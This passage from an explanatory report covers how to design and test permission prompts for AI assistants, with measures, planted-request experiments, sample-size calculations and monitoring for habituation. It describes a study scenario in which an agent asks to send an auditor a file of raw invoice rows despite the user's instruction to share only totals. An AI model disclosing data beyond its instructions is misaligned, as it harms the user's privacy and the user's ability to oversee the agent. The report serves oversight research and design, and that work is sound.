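Duties are also hard to assign when several companies work on one errand. One firm may supply the language model, another the agent, a third the booking tool and a fourth the hotel's system. As Jenkins and colleagues explain, existing laws assign obligations by role and sector, which don't match such a chain. If the hotel's system leaks Ana's details, each firm can blame another. If the company that offers the assistant were responsible for what it sends and to whom, she would at least have one place to complain.

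Proof of understanding would help more with one-time decisions than with repeated ones. A short question when Ana connects her mailbox, such as "Who else's messages will the assistant be able to read?", would take seconds and might change her mind. Asking it before each of eleven disclosures would be too much, and it wouldn't keep her attentive for long. Participants in Vance and colleagues' app store experiment had also passed a quiz, but they still became habituated.

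For assistants, the company's duties should come first. They should cover what no reasonable user would want or no user could judge, including most of the company's own secondary uses of data. Giving users a choice makes sense where they want different things and know something the company doesn't. This division also means fewer questions for users, because a company that may not sell health data doesn't have to ask Ana about selling hers.

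### A checklist before release

- **Refusing is as easy as agreeing.** Both buttons are on the same screen and equally visible. If the user ignores an optional request, the assistant shares and saves nothing.
- **A refusal lasts.** The assistant doesn't ask again the next day, and another tool doesn't send the same information.
- **Each setting shows its current state, its default and its main exception.** For a temporary chat, this could be "Not used for memory. Deleted from our servers after 30 days."
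- **Someone has tested each control end to end.** They have planted an invented detail, used the control and looked for the detail everywhere it could have gone, including reopened tasks, backups and other companies' tools.
- **Opt-outs travel with the data.** Where another company's agent can't receive them, the assistant withholds the data or tells the user before sending it.
- **Health and similar data have their own question for each purpose.** The company has first removed the purposes it can do without.
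- **Past permissions are on one page.** Each entry names the data, the recipient, the date of the grant and its last use, with a button to withdraw it. Withdrawal also stops scheduled jobs and old tasks that the user reopens.
- **Updates don't widen old permissions.** New tools, recipients and purposes start switched off.

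## Testing a design before and after release

A product can pass every item on that checklist and still fail to protect its users, because a working "Refuse" button helps only the people who press it at the right moment. To find out whether they do, a designer has to watch people use the assistant and count what goes wrong.

### Seven measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | How a bad design can score well |
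|---|---|---|
| Unwanted flows stopped | Share of unwanted disclosures that the user or the software blocks | It blocks everything |
| Wanted flows completed | Share of the disclosures a task needs that go through | It allows everything |
| Prompts per day | Number of times the assistant stops to ask | It never asks |
| Total time | Time spent answering prompts, writing rules and repairing mistakes | Users click without reading |
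| Comprehension | Share of users who can say what data would go to whom, and with what result | Users understand a bad request and approve it anyway |
| Regret | Share of past disclosures that users object to when they see them listed | The harm hasn't happened yet, or users don't recognise it |
| Preference match | Share of outcomes that agree with what users said beforehand | Users answered without picturing the real case |

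Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, used several of these measures together. They had 80 volunteers approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looked fine unless the volunteer knew that the agent had filled the file with raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

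Each volunteer used one of four designs. The most basic briefly described the action, and another gave its exact details. A third added the user's instructions and a log of every step. The last contained the same facts as the log, plus a sentence linking the earlier steps to the request.

| Result | Short description | Exact details | Full log | Linked summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
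| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

A team that measured only speed and completed tasks would choose the short description, even though people who saw it approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The linked summary takes twice as long, which would add about three minutes for Ana over eleven prompts, but about half a minute over the two prompts left in her errand.

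Regret and preference match depend on the user's own view of what was unwanted. At the end of the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants saw a list of what the assistant had done and marked each action "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". A product could show Ana such a list a week after her trip, when she knows more about the consequences. The list should include what the assistant blocked, since she may regret that too.

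Stated preferences need similar care. Among participants who wrote their own rules, Yan found 56 cases where someone had answered "never" to a similar example beforehand but was later asked to approve a request. They approved 24 of them. Some may have had a good reason to change their minds, so a mismatch doesn't prove a mistake, but it is a reason to ask people about the decision.

### Planting a request that users should refuse

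Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use, so a designer who waits for real ones will learn very little. A planted-event test supplies one. For an assistant that books travel, it could work like this:

1. Write a request that a careful user would refuse, such as emailing a passport photo to an address that isn't the hotel's. Write a harmless version that differs only in the address.
2. Give participants ordinary errands for an invented traveller, without telling them that the study is about permissions.
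3. Randomly assign each person to the old or new design, to the dangerous or harmless request, and to a number of earlier prompts, such as 5, 20 or 60.
4. Show the request when they reach that number, and record their answer and how long they took.
5. Ask them what the request would have done, then explain the test.

The results of Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers may combine the effect of repeated prompts with differences between people. Randomising how many earlier prompts each person sees separates the two.

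An experiment by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, shows why a test needs a harmless version of the request. They paid people to review online games, and one game's website showed a fake permission request. It asked for access either to a cookie, a small file that websites routinely store, or to every file on the computer. With an ordinary dialog box, 51% of people allowed access to every file, compared with 19% when the dialog highlighted the permission and made people wait ten seconds before agreeing. But approvals of the harmless request fell about as much, from 57% to 24%, so the wait seems to have put people off both requests.

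The follow-up question in step 5 can reveal why people approve. In another of the team's experiments, a fake dialog offered software from "Miicr0s0ft", and one version made people retype the publisher's name before installing. Of the 96 people who saw that version, 31 chose to install the software, but only eight of those 31 failed to identify the publisher afterwards. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the odd name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software, so making the name more prominent wouldn't have changed their minds.

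A planted request should not disclose anything real, however the user answers it. The assistant must also not save a test approval as a standing permission. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues drew their dialogs inside a web page, so nothing was installed whichever button people pressed. The university's ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers explained it to participants afterwards and asked about any unexpected harm. Fewer than 2% of participants found the deception objectionable. Yan's experiment had no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to a board, but participants gave consent and the assistant was simulated. A company without its own board can pay for an independent review.

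Testing with real customers requires more care, because someone who thinks they have emailed their passport to a stranger may cancel the passport. The company should plant requests only for customers who have agreed to occasional tests, and the assistant should reveal each test as soon as the customer answers.

### How many people the test needs

Each person should meet only one planted request, because a second could give the test away. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

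n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the share of people who refuse the dangerous request with the old design, and p₂ is the share with the new one. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

Suppose people refuse 13.6% of dangerous requests with the old design, as Anthropic's testers did, and the designer hopes to raise this to 30%:

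n = 7.84 × (0.1175 + 0.21) ÷ 0.0269 ≈ 96

About 100 people per group would therefore be enough. Smaller improvements need much larger groups.

| Refusals with the new design | People per group |
|---|---|
| 40% | About 40 |
| 30% | About 100 |
| 25% | About 185 |
| 20% | About 530 |

Only people who reach the planted request count toward the group size, and many may not reach it. In the fake software experiment, 44% of those who started never got that far. At that rate, the designer would have to recruit about 180 people per group to end up with 100.

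Testing the harmless request requires separate groups of people, and these may have to be larger. If people normally approve 95% of harmless requests, showing that a new design hasn't lowered the approval rate by more than five percentage points requires about 300 people per group. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment couldn't rule out a drop of that size.

Testing whether a new design slows habituation takes even more people. Suppose refusals fall from 17% to 5% over many prompts with the old design but stay at 30% with the new one. Detecting that difference in decline takes about 330 people in each of four groups, with an early and a late group for each design.

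Collecting several answers from each person helps less than it seems to, because someone who is careless with one request is likely to be careless with the next. Hossain and colleagues tested each design on 20 people, who each judged six unsafe requests. After statistical adjustment, the linked summary could have led to anywhere from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals than the full log to 3.8 points more. With one answer per person, detecting the observed difference would take about 460 people per design.

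### Why short studies flatter a new notice

A new notice attracts attention partly because it is new. In the fake software experiment, a yellow-on-black highlight worked surprisingly well the first time people saw it. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues then had other people answer the same dialog repeatedly for two and a half minutes, before changing its text to tell them to press "No". The first time the new text appeared, only 15% of people with the highlight pressed "No", compared with 14% of those with plain text. With designs that made people wait or do something before continuing, 44% to 74% did.

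In the team's follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, described earlier, repetition cut the share of people who noticed a changed message to about a third. Two designs that forced people to interact with the changed text showed no such decline. For rare, serious requests, an assistant could similarly have Ana select the recipient's address instead of just pressing "Approve".

Laboratory participants may also expect unsafe requests. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and people refused 45% of those even with the short description. Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among routine ones, refused it far less often. The tasks and participants differed too, but a test with many unsafe requests probably makes people more alert than they would be at work.

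Short studies can still be useful if they repeat the notice often enough. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) followed people for five days and concluded that single-session studies can validly replace longer ones for measuring habituation (*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*). But a single session can't show what people do with their own data, whether their attention recovers overnight, or if they eventually turn the notice off.

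A field trial can run for four to six weeks. Everyone could use the old design for the first week to provide a baseline, and the tester would then randomly move half of them to the new one. After that, each person would receive one planted request in a randomly chosen week. The tester also has to count people who leave, because if a new notice drives away impatient users, the results from those who stay will make it look better than it is. In the three-week app store experiment described earlier, 32 of 134 students did not continue beyond the first week.

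A long trial also shows which settings people end up using, rather than the ones they intend to use. *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) analysed records from more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a tool that helps people spend less time online. Users typically began with demanding restrictions and drifted to easier ones. Yet many wouldn't save the easy setting as their preference and kept choosing to be asked again next visit, apparently because they expected to return to the harder one soon. Someone who switches an assistant like Ana's from "ask" to "allow" for a busy afternoon may also expect to switch back soon and not do so. Elangovan and colleagues, whose participants saw Safety Nudges for only about a week, also call for longer trials to see whether attention lasts after the novelty wears off.

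### Watching for decay after release

After release, the company can track how people's refusal rates change as they see more requests. It should compare each person's early and later rates, because heavy users may differ from light ones. The refusal rate alone can't show how attentive people are, so the company should also repeat the planted-event test every few months with customers who have agreed to it.

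Decision time is another clue, and a better one when compared with how long the request takes to read. At four words a second, 30 words take seven or eight seconds, so someone who approves within one second hasn't read them all. A drop in decision time is weaker evidence, because people naturally get faster with practice. One of Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' designs, which made users drag the mouse across the text, took a median of 37 seconds the first time and under five seconds later. Time pressure may cause quick approvals rather than the prompt, as it did for some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied.

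The company should also track "always allow" choices, because the actions they cover no longer produce prompts and so aren't counted in the refusal rate. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Claude Code's auto mode now ignores rules this broad.

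This monitoring doesn't require recording the content of requests. For each prompt, the assistant can record the design version, the answer, a rough decision time and a rough count of earlier prompts, without the message, recipient or file name. Even the type of data can be revealing, so "sensitive" is a safer label than "health". To measure regret, Ana's device could show her the list of past disclosures and send the company only a count of those she objected to.

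Rough figures protect people's privacy better than exact ones. Chrome's model for predicting refusals uses data only from people who agreed to share it. Chrome rounds each person's rates of granting and refusing permission to one decimal place and groups the number of prompts into ranges. Harbach and colleagues found that this cut the chance of a record being unique to one user from 2.5% to 0.2%, while Chrome still chose the same kind of prompt more than 99% of the time. People who agree to share data may behave differently from those who don't, so the company should check the results against its field trial.

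### Warning signs and what to change

Before release, the team should decide how much each measure must change for the team to act. Otherwise, it can explain away each small decline. The same symptom can have several causes, so the changes suggested below are starting points to test.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| People refuse fewer planted requests after many prompts | Habituation | Remove routine prompts, and have users select the key detail in serious ones |
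| Approvals of dangerous and harmless requests fall together | The design is tiresome and doesn't make the difference clear | Remove the delay and put the important detail in the headline |
| Many people approve before they could have read the request | It is too long, too frequent or badly timed | Shorten it and wait for a pause in the user's work |
| People understand a dangerous request but approve it | They think something else will protect them | State the consequence, or have the software block the action |
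| Broad "always allow" rules spread, or people turn prompts off | Prompts are too frequent or don't help people decide | Cut prompts, and offer narrower permissions that expire |
| People approve disclosures and regret them later | The harm becomes clear only afterwards | Send less data, or hold the message while the user can still cancel |
| People finish tasks by hand after a block | The rules stop wanted flows | Narrow the rules and offer one-time exceptions |
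| Choices contradict earlier preferences | The earlier question was too general, or circumstances changed | Ask about a specific recipient and purpose |
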